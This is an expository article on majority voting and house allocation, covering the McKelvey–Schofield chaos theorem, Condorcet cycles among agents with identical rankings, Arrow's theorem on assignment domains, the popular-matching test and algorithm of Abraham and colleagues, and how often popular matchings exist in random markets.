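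The requirement also applies to large electorates. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended Plott's theorem to a continuous distribution of voters. At an unbeaten policy, the share of voters who want to move in any given range of directions must equal the share who want to move in the opposite range.

A small disagreement can destroy the symmetry. Suppose three council members decide how many millions to spend on schools and roads. They all want to spend 20 on roads, but their ideal amounts for schools are 10, 15 and 20. The policy (15, 20), which spends 15 on schools and 20 on roads, wins. But if the middle member wants to spend 21 on roads, the three ideal points, (10, 20), (15, 21) and (20, 20), form a very flat triangle, and every policy loses to some other policy.

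The proof works for any three ideal points that form a triangle. No policy lies on all three sides. If a policy is not on the side that joins two members' ideal points, the nearest point on that side is closer to both ideals, so these two members vote for it. So every policy loses to another. The old winner, (15, 20), loses to (14.8, 20.5), which the first two members prefer.

If the council votes on schools and roads separately, it still chooses (15, 20), because 15 and 20 are the median ideals for the two items. This policy loses only to proposals that change both amounts. Miller gives such separate votes as an example of how institutional rules can produce stability that majority preferences alone do not.

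Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal point in a space of two or more dimensions, and no policy is unbeaten, then a sequence of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the conclusion to virtually all policies under much weaker assumptions about preferences: continuous utility functions can represent them, and no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The sequence can even end at a policy when there is another that every voter prefers to it.

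Miller explains how such a sequence works when voters judge policies by distance. Any policy loses to some other policy further from the centre of the voters' ideal points. The group can repeat this step until it reaches a policy so remote that the original one beats it, which completes a cycle. Each step may rely on a different majority.

The political scientist Norman Schofield proved a related theorem in 1978, and his theorem and McKelvey's are often called the McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem. Schofield assumed differentiable preferences and studied continuous paths, along which policy changes gradually rather than in jumps. In two dimensions, Miller points out, these paths stay essentially among the Pareto-optimal policies, whereas McKelvey's sequences can leave them.

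"Chaos" exaggerates what these theorems imply for actual votes. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that moving policy toward the centre is much easier than moving it away. They measure how far the voters are from perfect symmetry by the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the ideal points on either side. One vote can move policy away from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. In the council example the radius is about 0.5, so each vote can move policy outward by less than one million, and reaching an extreme budget would take many carefully chosen votes.

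Requiring a larger majority can also make decisions in several dimensions stable, although it does not help with dividing money. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the average voter's favourite policy.

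## Three people who rank three houses in the same order

Three agents must divide three houses, and all of them rank a first, b second and c last. Every possible assignment loses a majority vote to another one. Abraham and colleagues used this market to show that a popular matching may not exist, and Kavitha, Király and colleagues use it as an example of a vote without a weak Condorcet winner in *The popular assignment problem* (2021).

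### Six assignments and fifteen votes

In the allocation (a, b, c), agent 1 has the best house and agent 3 the worst. Agents 2 and 3 prefer (c, a, b), where they each move up one place and agent 1 takes c, so it wins by two votes to one. If whoever now has the best house takes the worst and the other two move up, the result is (b, c, a), which beats (c, a, b) by the same margin. A third such change also wins by two votes to one and leads back to (a, b, c). Over the three votes, each agent has voted for two of the changes and against one.

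The other three assignments form a second cycle of the same kind. Each of the remaining nine pairs has one assignment from each cycle. Between the two assignments in such a pair, two agents swap houses and the third keeps the same one. The two who swap vote against each other and the third abstains, so all nine votes are ties. The table lists the results of all fifteen votes, which can also be drawn as a diagram with arrows called the majority graph.

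| Assignment | Beats (2 : 1) | Loses to (1 : 2) | Ties with (1 : 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b, c) | (b, c, a) | (c, a, b) | all three in the second cycle |
| (b, c, a) | (c, a, b) | (a, b, c) | all three in the second cycle |
| (c, a, b) | (a, b, c) | (b, c, a) | all three in the second cycle |
| (a, c, b) | (b, a, c) | (c, b, a) | all three in the first cycle |
| (b, a, c) | (c, b, a) | (a, c, b) | all three in the first cycle |
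| (c, b, a) | (a, c, b) | (b, a, c) | all three in the first cycle |

Every assignment loses once, so there is no weak Condorcet winner.

Repeated votes never reach an assignment that the agents would not vote to change, although McCutchen observes in *Least-Unpopularity-Factor Matching* that one would expect people who keep voting for improvements to reach one eventually. Each change moves two agents up by one place and one agent down by two, so the average place stays the same. The change still wins because majority voting counts the two small gains as two votes and the one large loss as one.

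As Brandt and colleagues point out, the results would be the same if all three agents ranked b first, c second and a last, or c first, a second and b last. Each winning change moves the agent in b to a, the agent in c to b, and the agent in a to c. If b is the best house and a the worst, the agent who leaves b loses and the other two gain, so the vote is still two to one. Someone who knew the result of every vote on assignments therefore could not tell which house the agents like best. Such ambiguity is rare with four or more agents, where more than 99% of majority graphs can come from only one profile.

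### The same rankings as in the three-voter cycle

Within each cycle, every agent receives a different house in each of the three assignments, so she is never indifferent between two assignments. The agents rank the assignments in the second cycle as follows.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice (she gets a) | (a, c, b) | (b, a, c) | (c, b, a) |
| Middle choice (she gets b) | (b, a, c) | (c, b, a) | (a, c, b) |
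| Bottom choice (she gets c) | (c, b, a) | (a, c, b) | (b, a, c) |

If we call the assignments in the first column A, B and C, the agents rank them ABC, BCA and CAB. The three voters in the standard example of the Condorcet paradox have the same rankings, in the same order. The first cycle also contains these three rankings, but with two of the agents swapped.

Three agents who rank the houses identically can therefore disagree about the assignments in a way that produces a majority cycle. In an election, voters who share a favourite all get what they want if that candidate wins. But only one agent can live in house a, so agents who all want it most must compete for it, and the more similar their rankings are, the more they compete for the same houses.

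The agents all rank the houses in the same order, and their rankings are single-peaked, because if the houses stand on a line in the order a, b, c, everyone's peak is at a. In a vote on the houses, a would beat b and c by three votes to none. But each assignment in the table above is best for one agent, middle for another and worst for the third, so the rankings of assignments violate Sen's value restriction. Black's and Sen's theorems therefore do not apply, because their conditions concern rankings of the alternatives on the ballot, which here are assignments.

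This also limits what a restriction on house rankings can achieve. In an election, an odd number of voters who choose freely from a suitable list of rankings, such as the single-peaked ones, never produce a cycle. No list of strict rankings offers the same protection when three or more agents share out an equal number of houses, because all of them may choose the same ranking. Even a list with only one ranking, which would make an election unanimous, guarantees that no allocation of the houses is a weak Condorcet winner. A restriction that rules out the paradox has to prevent the agents from all having the same ranking.

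McCutchen suspected that the problem would be common in practice for this reason, since people often have similar views about which positions are desirable.

### Larger groups with one common ranking

The same move works for any larger number of agents. The holder of the best house takes the worst one, and everyone else moves up one place. With n agents, the change wins by n − 1 votes to one. The table shows an example with five agents who all rank the houses a, b, c, d, e.

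| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Only vote against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | b | c | d | e | |
| After the first vote | e | a | b | c | d | Agent 1 |
| After the second vote | d | e | a | b | c | Agent 2 |
| After the third vote | c | d | e | a | b | Agent 3 |
| After the fourth vote | b | c | d | e | a | Agent 4 |
| After the fifth vote | a | b | c | d | e | Agent 5 |

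Each change wins by four votes to one, and after five votes the agents return to their original assignment. The 120 assignments form 24 such cycles of five assignments each.

Unlike in the market with three agents, an assignment can also lose to assignments outside its own cycle. If agents 1, 2 and 3 rotate a, b and c among themselves while agents 4 and 5 keep their houses, the change wins by two votes to one. Each assignment beats 37 others, loses to 37 and ties with 45. These numbers are the same for every assignment because all the agents have the same ranking, so renaming the agents can turn any assignment into any other. The group therefore can't use the number of wins and losses to choose between assignments.

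Requiring a larger majority helps only in small groups. If a change needs three quarters of the votes cast, three agents could keep any assignment, because two votes out of three are not enough, but five agents could still overturn any assignment, because four votes out of five are 80%. A threshold of 90% fails for ten or more agents, and any threshold short of unanimity fails if the group is large enough. The 64% that Caplin and Nalebuff found sufficient under their conditions is too low even for three agents.

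In *The least-unpopularity-factor and least-unpopularity-margin criteria* (2008), McCutchen measures how badly an assignment can lose. The unpopularity factor is the highest ratio of votes for a rival to votes against it, over all rivals. It is 2 for every assignment in the market with three agents, and n − 1 if n agents share a ranking. No Pareto-optimal assignment can have a higher factor, because at least one agent must vote against any change.

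In these markets, nobody can move to a better house unless someone else moves to a worse one. Every assignment is therefore Pareto-optimal, and none would lose if a change required unanimity. According to Brandt and colleagues, all assignments are Pareto-optimal only when all agents have the same preferences. With five agents who share a ranking, all 120 assignments are unbeaten under a unanimity rule, but every one of them loses to some other assignment under majority rule.

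As in the division of money, a change can leave only one person opposed. That person may give up very little when money is divided, but when houses are reallocated and everyone else gains, she has to move from the best house to the worst.

### Three people and two houses

The paradox does not require the number of houses to equal the number of agents. Connor, Langevin and colleagues (2025) give a smaller example in *The Popular Dimension of Matchings*, with three agents and two houses, x and y. All three agents prefer x to y, and y to having no house.

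In any matching, at least one agent has no house. Suppose this is agent 3. At least one of the other two does not have x. Suppose this is agent 2. If agent 2 gets x and agent 3 gets y, both are better off and only agent 1 can be worse off, so the original matching loses to the new one. This argument applies to all 13 possible matchings, including those that leave a house empty.

This is the three-house market with "no house" in place of house c. Suppose agent 1 has x, agent 2 has y and agent 3 has nothing. The winning change gives y to agent 3 and x to agent 2 and leaves agent 1 with nothing, so the agent who started with the best option again ends up with the worst.

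It also doesn't matter in the original market whether agents may go without a house. Abraham and colleagues allow it, while Kavitha and colleagues require that everyone receives one. If a matching that leaves someone without a house wins a vote, giving the empty houses to the agents without one can only add to its votes. So every assignment that loses to an incomplete matching also loses to a complete one.

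### Groups that do not fully agree

With three agents and three houses, the paradox occurs only if all the rankings are identical. If all three agents have different favourites, each can get hers. If exactly two share a favourite, one of them can get it, the third agent can get her own favourite, and the remaining agent gets the last house. Only she could gain from a change, but she would have to take a house from someone who likes it best and would vote against the change.

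In the last case, all three agents rank a first but disagree about the second-best house. One agent can then have a while the other two each have their second choice. Those two can only do better by getting a, but only one of them can have it, and the agent who gives it up votes against the change. The assignment therefore never loses. For example, if agent 3 in the original market reverses her order of b and c, then (a, b, c) becomes a weak Condorcet winner.

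With four agents, a popular assignment can fail to exist even when the agents agree less closely. The following profile has none, although no two agents have the same ranking and one has a different favourite.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | a | a | a | d |
| Second choice | b | b | d | c |
| Third choice | c | d | b | b |
| Fourth choice | d | c | c | a |

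If agent 4 has d, the other three agents have one each of a, b and c. They rank d differently, but they all prefer a to b and b to c. A rotation that gives a to the agent who has b, b to the agent who has c, and c to the agent who has a therefore wins by two votes to one.

If agent 4 does not have house d, she can take it from its holder, who takes house a in return. The agent who had a moves into the house agent 4 left. Agent 4 and the agent who gave up d now have their favourite houses, so two agents vote for the change and at most one votes against it. If agent 4 herself had a, she and the holder of d just swap houses, and nobody votes against the change.

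The example extends to any larger number of agents. Suppose a fifth agent joins with a new house e, which she ranks first and the others rank last. If she has e, the previous argument applies to the other four. If someone else has it, that person and the fifth agent both gain by swapping. Further agents can join in the same way, each with a house that only she wants. So one contested part of a market can prevent a popular assignment even if everyone else can get their first choice.

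### Arrow's theorem for assignments

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to every rule that turns each profile of individual rankings into a collective ranking, possibly with ties. With three or more alternatives and an unrestricted domain, no such rule satisfies all three of the following conditions. If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group must prefer x to y. The group's ranking of x and y may depend only on how the individuals rank these two alternatives. Nobody may be a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always follows. Majority voting satisfies these conditions, but when there is a cycle its results do not form a ranking.

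The proof uses particular preference profiles that may not exist if each agent cares only about her own house. Le Breton and Bordes (1990), in *Arrovian theorems for economic domains*, proved that the theorem still holds for assignments if there are at least four agents and as many houses as agents. Agents may rank the houses in any way, with or without ties.

Le Breton and Weymark (2002) present the proof for five or more agents in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*. Suppose n agents stand in a circle and repeatedly pass their houses to the next person. This produces n assignments before the houses return to where they started, and each agent has a different house in each assignment. The agents can therefore rank these n assignments in any way, so Arrow's original theorem applies to this set of assignments, and some agent must be a dictator over it.

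All n! assignments belong to groups of this kind, and swapping two houses throughout one group produces another. With at least five agents, some sets of three assignments include assignments from both groups and still give every agent three different houses. Arrow's theorem applies to these sets too, and because they overlap, the two groups must have the same dictator. A series of swaps connects any two groups, so the same agent dictates within all of them. The rest of the proof shows that she also dictates comparisons between assignments from different groups.

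With three agents the proof fails because there are only two groups, the two majority cycles, and they have no such overlap. Any two assignments from different cycles give one agent the same house. Le Breton and Weymark describe a rule that exploits this by following agent 1's preferences within the first cycle and agent 2's within the second, and ranking every assignment in the first cycle above every assignment in the second. The Pareto condition does not restrict comparisons between the cycles, because the agent who gets the same house is indifferent.

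This rule is a poor way to allocate houses. Suppose agent 1 prefers b to a and agent 2 prefers a to b. Both would gain from switching from (a, b, c) to (b, a, c), and it would not affect agent 3, but the rule still ranks (a, b, c) higher.

A stronger Pareto condition excludes it by requiring the group to prefer any change that helps someone and hurts nobody. *Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Ünver, 2022) applies this condition to methods that always choose the top assignment in the group's ranking and never reward an agent for misreporting her preferences. If the group has to rank all assignments, the only such methods are "almost sequential dictatorships", in which agents pick houses one after another, earlier picks may determine who picks next, and majority voting can play a part only when there are two possible outcomes. If the group may leave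 some assignments unranked, more methods are possible, including some in which agents trade houses they control.

Le Breton and Bordes also proved Arrow's theorem for two kinds of markets in which people care only about their partners. If each member of one group marries a member of another, the theorem holds when each group has at least four people. If the members of a single group form pairs, such as students who share double rooms, four people are enough. Four students can form pairs in only three ways, and each student has a different roommate each time, so each can rank the three pairings in any order, just as a voter can rank three candidates.

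Arrow's conditions can be easy to satisfy even where majority voting always fails. Suppose there are at least three agents, and in every possible profile all agents share the same strict ranking of the houses. Then no profile has a weak Condorcet winner. But the agents also never all strictly prefer one assignment to another, so any ranking of the assignments satisfies the Pareto condition. A fixed ranking that ignores everyone's preferences therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions.

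Le Breton and Weymark have a similar example with divisible goods. People divide fixed amounts of several goods, and in each profile they all have the same preferences over bundles. A rule can then satisfy Arrow's conditions by always ranking the equal division first and following one person's preferences in every other comparison.

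## Six applicants and six posts: testing whether a weak Condorcet winner exists

With three agents and three houses, fifteen pairwise votes are enough to determine whether a weak Condorcet winner exists. But twenty agents and twenty houses have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, and a computer counting a billion votes per second would need 77 years to compare only one of them with all the others.

But the twenty lists of houses have only 400 entries in total, and the test that Abraham and colleagues found ultimately needs just two from each list.

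### The two conditions

The test assumes strict rankings. An f-house is a house that at least one agent ranks first. An agent's s-house is the best-ranked house on her list among those that nobody ranks first. A matching is popular if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Every f-house is taken.
2. Every agent has her first choice or her s-house.

Abraham and colleagues cover agents who list only some of the houses by adding a "last resort" to the end of every agent's list. This is an imaginary house that only that agent can take, and it stands for getting nothing. If all the real houses on her list are f-houses, her last resort is her s-house. When n agents each rank all n houses, an agent's last resort is her s-house only if all their favourites differ, and then everyone gets her favourite.

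The order of the houses below an agent's s-house does not affect the test. The order of the houses between her first choice and her s-house, each of which is another agent's first choice, does not affect it either.

Under these conditions, an agent who misses her first choice gets her favourite among the houses that nobody ranks first, so she envies only agents who got their own first choice. *Minimal Envy and Popular Matchings* (Kondratev and Nesterov, 2019) shows that if popular matchings exist, they are exactly the matchings that minimise envy in two stages. The first stage minimises the number of agents without their favourite house, and the second minimises the number of these agents who would prefer another of the remaining houses.

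### Why a popular matching must meet them

Suppose a matching is popular. Then the holder of every f-house must be someone who ranks it first. If the house were empty, an agent who ranks it first could move in, and the change would win by one vote to none. If Bob had the house but liked another one best, while Ann ranked Bob's house first, the following change would win:

- Ann takes Bob's house.
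- Bob takes his own favourite.
- Whoever had Bob's favourite takes what Ann left behind, or nothing.

Ann and Bob both gain and at most one person loses. If Ann herself had Bob's favourite, the two just swap and nobody loses.

So nobody has a house that she ranks strictly between her first choice and her s-house, because all such houses are f-houses and their holders rank them first.

It remains to show that nobody has anything worse than her s-house. Suppose Ann does. If her s-house is empty, she can move in without making anyone worse off. If Bob has it, it isn't his favourite, because nobody ranks an s-house first. So Ann takes her s-house from Bob, Bob takes his favourite, and the holder of Bob's favourite takes what Ann left behind. Again two agents gain and at most one loses. The same exchange defeats every assignment in the market with three identical rankings.

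### Why the conditions are enough

Suppose a matching meets both conditions and Ann votes for a rival matching. She does not have her first choice, so she has her s-house, and the rival gives her a house she likes better. Every house she ranks above her s-house is an f-house, so someone, say Bob, already has the one she would get. Bob has either his first choice or his s-house, and an f-house is never an s-house, so this house must be his first choice. He loses it to Ann under the rival, so he votes against the rival.

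Each agent who votes for the rival gets a different house and therefore displaces a different person. The rival has at least as many votes against it as for it, so it cannot win.

### The six applicants

Abraham and colleagues illustrate the test with six applicants, a1 to a6, and six posts, p1 to p6, which correspond to houses. Each applicant lists three posts. The f-houses are p1, p2 and p3.

| Applicant | List | First choice | s-house |
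|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | p1, p2, p3 | p1 | last resort |
| a2 | p1, p5, p4 | p1 | p5 |
| a3 | p2, p1, p3 | p2 | last resort |
| a4 | p2, p3, p6 | p2 | p6 |
| a5 | p2, p6, p4 | p2 | p6 |
| a6 | p3, p2, p5 | p3 | p5 |

The reduced graph links each applicant only to her first choice and her s-house. Here it has three connected components, one of which is the single post p4.

```
nothing -- a1 -- p1 -- a2 -- p5 -- a6 -- p3

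                     /-- a4 --\
nothing -- a3 -- p2 <          > p6
                     \-- a5 --/

p4
```

Only a6 ranks p3 first, so she must have it. Applicants a4 and a5 can only have p2 or p6, so they take one each and a3 gets nothing. Either a1 or a2 must have p1. If a1 has it, a2 gets p5, and if a2 has it, a1 gets nothing. Who gets p1 doesn't affect how a4 and a5 divide p2 and p6, so there are four popular matchings.

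| a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | a5 | a6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | p5 | nothing | p2 | p6 | p3 |
| p1 | p5 | nothing | p6 | p2 | p3 |
| nothing | p1 | nothing | p2 | p6 | p3 |
| nothing | p1 | nothing | p6 | p2 | p3 |

All four leave someone without a post, although a matching can give all six applicants a post from their lists: p1 to a1, p5 to a2, p2 to a3, p6 to a4, p4 to a5 and p3 to a6. But if a5 moves up to p6, a4 moves up to p2 and a3 is left without a post, the new matching beats this one by two votes to one.

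### One changed list

Suppose a3 now lists p2, p3 and p6, as a4 does. The f-houses stay the same, but a3's s-house becomes p6. The second condition requires a3, a4 and a5 each to get p2 or p6. Only two of them can, so no popular matching exists.

Every applicant can again get a listed post, so the following matching is a plausible candidate. The table shows another matching that beats it.

| Applicant | Candidate | Rival | Vote |
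|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | p1 | p1 | abstains |
| a2 | p5 | p5 | abstains |
| a3 | p6 | p2 | for the rival |
| a4 | p2 | nothing | for the candidate |
| a5 | p4 | p6 | for the rival |
| a6 | p3 | p3 | abstains |

The rival loses in turn, because a3, a4 and a5 compete for two posts just as the three people in the earlier example compete for two houses.

The only difference from the original market is that a3 is willing to take a post that is nobody's favourite. If she removes p6 from her new list, a popular matching exists again, but she gets no post. More generally, Mahdian (2006) points out in *Random Popular Matchings* that shortening agents' lists can only make a popular matching more likely to exist. This is because the first choices stay the same, and an agent whose s-house disappears from her list gets a last resort that nobody else competes for.

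### Counting lines and points

Mahdian restates the test using a drawing in which each house is a point and each agent is a line from her first choice to her s-house. A popular matching exists exactly when no connected piece of the drawing has more lines than points. Mahdian assumes that agents rank all the houses, but Ruangwises and Itoh (2016) observe in *Random Popular Matchings with Incomplete Preference Lists* that the same proof works for shorter lists if last resorts count as points.

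To meet the second condition, each line must take one of its two end points, and no two lines may take the same one. This is clearly impossible in a piece with more lines than points. In any other piece, it always works. A connected piece with k points has at least k − 1 lines, so only two cases remain:

- With k − 1 lines, the piece has no loop. Choose any point to leave free, and let every line take the end that is further from it.
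- With k lines, the piece has exactly one loop. Go round the loop in either direction and let each line take the next point. Every other line takes the end that is further from the loop.

This may leave an f-house empty. If so, an agent who ranks it first moves there from her s-house, which can stay empty.

In the original market with six applicants, the first piece has three lines and four points, the second has three lines and three points, and p4 has no lines. After the change to a3's list, the second piece has three lines but only two points, p2 and p6. The market with three identical rankings fails in the same way. All three agents rank a first and have b as their s-house, so three lines join a and b, and c has none.

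The test can fail even when no three agents have the same first choice and the same s-house. Suppose there are five agents and five houses, a to e. Agents 1 and 2 rank a first and c second, agent 3 ranks a first and d second, and agents 4 and 5 rank b first and d second. Their five lines form one connected piece with only four points, a, b, c and d, so there is no popular assignment.

We can also count the popular matchings from the drawing. A piece with a loop can be matched in two ways, one for each direction. A piece without a loop can be matched in one way for each s-house in it, because exactly one point stays free and it must be an s-house. In the six-applicant market, the piece without a loop contains two s-houses, p5 and a1's last resort, and the other piece has a loop, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 popular matchings. McDermid and Irving, in *Popular Matchings: Structure and Algorithms*,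 describe the set of all popular matchings with a related diagram, the switching graph.

When n agents rank all n houses and do not all have different favourites, the drawing has n lines and n points. If one piece had fewer lines than points, another would have more, and no popular assignment could exist. A popular assignment therefore requires every piece to have exactly one loop, so the number of popular assignments is zero or a power of two. A popular assignment also requires every house to be someone's first choice or someone's s-house. In the example with five agents, house e is neither, so no popular assignment exists.

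### The algorithm

Abraham and colleagues turn the test into a procedure that also finds a popular matching.

1. Mark the f-houses, and go down each list to find the agent's s-house.
2. If only one remaining agent is linked to a house, give it to her and remove both. Repeat this until no such house is left.
3. Remove the houses to which no remaining agent is linked.
4. If there are now fewer houses than agents, stop, because no popular matching exists. Otherwise the remaining links form separate loops. Go round each loop and give every agent the next house.
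5. If an f-house is empty, move in any agent who ranks it first.

In step 4, each remaining agent still has two links and each remaining house has at least two, so there cannot be more houses than agents. If the numbers are equal, every house has exactly two links.

In the six-applicant market, suppose the procedure starts with a1's last resort, which only a1 can take. Then only a2 is left for p1, and only a6 for p5. Applicant a3 takes her last resort, and a4 and a5 take p2 and p6. Since p3 is empty and a6 ranks it first, she moves there from p5. The result is a popular matching in which two applicants have no post. If the procedure starts with p3 instead, a6 takes it, a2 takes p5 and a1 takes p1, leaving only a3 without a post. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version that always finds a popular matching with as many filled posts as possible. It first places the applicants whose s-house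 is a real post, then places as many of the others as it can.

Both versions run in linear time, meaning the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of agents and houses plus the total length of the lists. If a thousand agents each rank a thousand houses, the lists have a million entries, which a computer can process almost instantly.

### Ties in the rankings

The strict test can go wrong if agents are indifferent between houses, and breaking the ties arbitrarily does not fix this. If three agents are indifferent between all three houses, every assignment is popular, but if we break all the ties in the order a, b, c, no assignment is. Breaking ties can also make an unpopular assignment pass the test. Suppose Ann likes a and b equally and Bob prefers a to b. If we break Ann's tie in favour of a, giving a to Ann and b to Bob passes the strict test. With her actual preferences, swapping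 the houses wins by one vote to none.

Abraham and colleagues generalise both conditions. The first now requires that as many agents as possible get one of their first choices. The second still requires that each agent gets a first choice or an s-house, but an s-house is now one of the agent's best-ranked houses among those that can stay unused while as many agents as possible get a first choice.

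A house can be one applicant's first choice and another's s-house. In a second example with six applicants, only a6 ranks p5 and p6 first, and she likes them equally. She needs only one of them, which leaves the other available, so p5 is a2's s-house even though a6 ranks it first.

A single tie can create a popular assignment. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank a above b above c, while agent 3 is indifferent between a and b and prefers both to c. At most two agents can get a first choice, which happens only when agent 3 gets b and one of the others gets a. This uses both a and b, so c is everyone's s-house. The popular assignments are (a, c, b) and (c, a, b).

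The test takes longer when lists can contain ties. For n agents and houses and lists of total length m, the number of steps grows like √n × m instead of n + m. If every agent is indifferent between all the houses on her list, finding a popular matching means giving as many agents as possible a house they accept. Allowing ties therefore makes the problem at least as hard as this classic matching problem.

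### Exchanges among three agents

With strict rankings, every winning change in the proof moves at most three agents. Kondratev and Nesterov base another test on this limit. They prove that a matching is popular if and only if no group of up to three agents would vote by majority to exchange houses among themselves or move into empty ones while everyone else stays put.

For one direction, a change that wins within the group also wins among all agents, because agents outside the group keep their houses and abstain.

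For the other direction, suppose every agent has a house and some rival assignment wins. The agents who move form one or more loops, in which each takes the house of the next. At least one loop has more gainers than losers, so two neighbours in it must both gain. Suppose these are Ann, who takes Bob's house, and Bob, who takes Carol's. The three can trade without the rest of the loop if Carol takes Ann's house. Ann and Bob vote for this exchange, so it wins even if Carol votes against it. If the loop has only two agents, both gain from a swap.

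If some houses are empty, the agents who move can also form a chain that starts with a move into an empty house. When most agents in the chain gain, either two neighbours in the chain both gain, or the agent who moves into the empty house gains, and she needs nobody's cooperation.

Checking groups of two would not be enough. A swap between two agents wins only if both gain. When three agents rank the houses identically, no two of them would agree to swap, yet every assignment loses to a rotation of the houses among the three. Three is the smallest group in which a majority can impose a loss on someone. Checking larger groups is unnecessary, because any exchange that a majority of them supports contains two agents who gain and whose gains require at most one other person to move.

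For ten agents and ten houses, there are 45 possible swaps and 240 possible rotations of three houses. So 285 votes are enough to check an assignment, whereas comparing it with every rival would take 3,628,799.

### Reaching a popular matching through random meetings

If a popular matching exists, a series of these small exchanges can reach it from any starting point. Kondratev and Nesterov show how this works with four agents.

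| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | a | d | a | d |
| Second choice | d | b | c | b |
| Third choice | b | a | b | c |
| Fourth choice | c | c | d | a |

The f-houses are a and d. The s-house is c for agent 3 and b for the others. The first stage gives each f-house to an agent who ranks it first. After that, if an agent has a house worse than her s-house, she takes her s-house, the agent who held it takes his favourite, and the agent who held that favourite gets the house the first agent gave up.

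| Step | Assignment | Agents who gain | Agents who lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (b, c, d, a) | | |
| First exchange | (a, c, b, d) | 1, 3 and 4 | none |
| Second exchange | (c, b, a, d) | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| Third exchange | (b, d, a, c) | 1 and 2 | 4 |
| Fourth exchange | (a, d, c, b) | 1 and 4 | 3 |

House c passes from agent 2 to agent 1, then to agent 4, and finally to agent 3, for whom it is the s-house. The final assignment is popular. For n agents, some path of at most (n² − n + 2)/2 exchanges always leads to a popular matching, so ten agents need at most 46 exchanges.

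Not every series of exchanges reaches a popular assignment. In the same market, the assignments (a, d, b, c), (c, d, a, b), (b, c, a, d) and (d, b, a, c) form a cycle in which each loses to the next by two votes to one. But agents 3 and 4 can leave the cycle at (a, d, b, c) by swapping houses, which produces the popular assignment from the table. If groups meet at random and every winning exchange has some chance of happening, the agents will eventually leave any such cycle. Once they reach a popular assignment, no group votes to leave it.

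This supports McCutchen's expectation that people who keep voting for improvements will eventually reach an assignment they do not want to change, but only in markets where a popular assignment exists. The process also differs from ordinary trade, in which everyone must consent, because it requires outvoted agents to give up their houses.

Kondratev and Nesterov leave open how long random meetings would take. They also cite a 2010 result by Abraham and Kavitha that a popular matching is never more than two votes away if all agents can vote on changes of any size. Large changes require much more information about people's preferences, and they fail if a single participant backs out.

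## Random house markets: how often weak Condorcet winners exist, compared with ordinary elections

Three agents who rank three houses identically have no popular assignment, but few markets of this size have identical rankings. If agents rank the houses at random, a popular assignment nearly always exists in small markets and almost never in large ones. This model applies the impartial culture to houses, so n agents strictly and independently rank n houses, with all rankings equally likely.

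### Exact counts for small markets

Suppose again that houses are points and each agent is a line from her first choice to her s-house (her favourite among the houses that nobody ranks first). A popular assignment exists unless some connected piece of this drawing has more lines than points.

Three agents can choose their favourite houses in 27 ways. For each of these, they can order their remaining two houses in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, which makes 216 profiles.

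| First choices | Ways to choose them | Profiles | Profiles without a popular assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 6 | 48 | 0 |
| Two agents agree | 18 | 144 | 0 |
| All the same | 3 | 24 | 6 |
| Total | 27 | 216 | 6 |

As before, a popular assignment fails to exist only when all three agents have the same ranking. Their three lines then join the same two houses. There are three options for the shared first choice and two for the shared second choice, so 3 × 2 = 6 of the 216 profiles have no popular assignment. The other 210, or 97.2%, have one.

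Four agents can choose their favourites in 256 ways, each of which occurs in 6⁴ = 1,296 profiles. The houses that nobody ranks first are equally likely to be a given agent's s-house, so we need only consider how the first choices are distributed.

| First choices | Ways to choose them | When no popular assignment exists | Probability | Profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four different houses | 168 | Never | 0 | 0 |
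| Two houses, split 3 : 1 | 48 | The three who agree also share an s-house | 1/4 | 15,552 |
| Two houses, split 2 : 2 | 36 | All four share an s-house | 1/8 | 5,832 |
| One house | 4 | Some house is nobody's first or second choice | 5/9 | 2,880 |

In total, 24,264 of the 331,776 profiles have no popular assignment, and the other 92.7% have at least one. More than half of the failures come from a 3:1 split, in which three agents want the same house and have the same fallback.

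With five agents, 3,211,845,120 of the 24,883,200,000 profiles have no popular assignment, so 87.1% have one. Scheel (2014), in *Structure and Characterization of Popular Matchings*, obtained the same three failure counts with a program that checks every possible profile, a method that becomes impractical beyond six agents. Counting the drawings in which every piece has exactly one loop is much faster. It shows that a popular assignment exists in 80.9% of profiles for six agents, 74.5% for seven, 68.2% for eight, 62.1% for nine and 56.2% for ten.

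### Simulations with ten and a hundred agents

Abraham and colleagues generated 1,000 random markets for each of many combinations of market size, list length and frequency of ties. With ten agents, ten houses, full lists and no ties, 556 of the 1,000 markets had a popular matching, close to the exact probability of 56.2%. With a hundred agents and full lists, none did.

The zero is expected, because extending the exact count to a hundred agents gives a probability of roughly eight in a million that a weak Condorcet winner exists. In large markets, each additional agent lowers the probability by about 12%.

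With a hundred agents and a hundred houses, about 37 houses are nobody's first choice. On average, about two of these are nobody's s-house either. A single such house rules out a popular assignment, which requires every house to be someone's first choice or s-house when there are as many houses as agents.

The simulations also included shorter lists and ties. The tie probability is the chance that an agent likes an entry on her list exactly as much as the one before it. The table shows how many of 1,000 markets, each with 100 agents and 100 houses, had a popular matching.

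| Tie probability | Lists of 2 houses | Lists of 3 | Lists of 4 | Lists of 5 | Lists of 6 | Lists of 10 | Lists of 20 | Full lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no ties) | 997 | 884 | 519 | 204 | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 956 | 807 | 534 | 346 | 28 | 0 | 1 |
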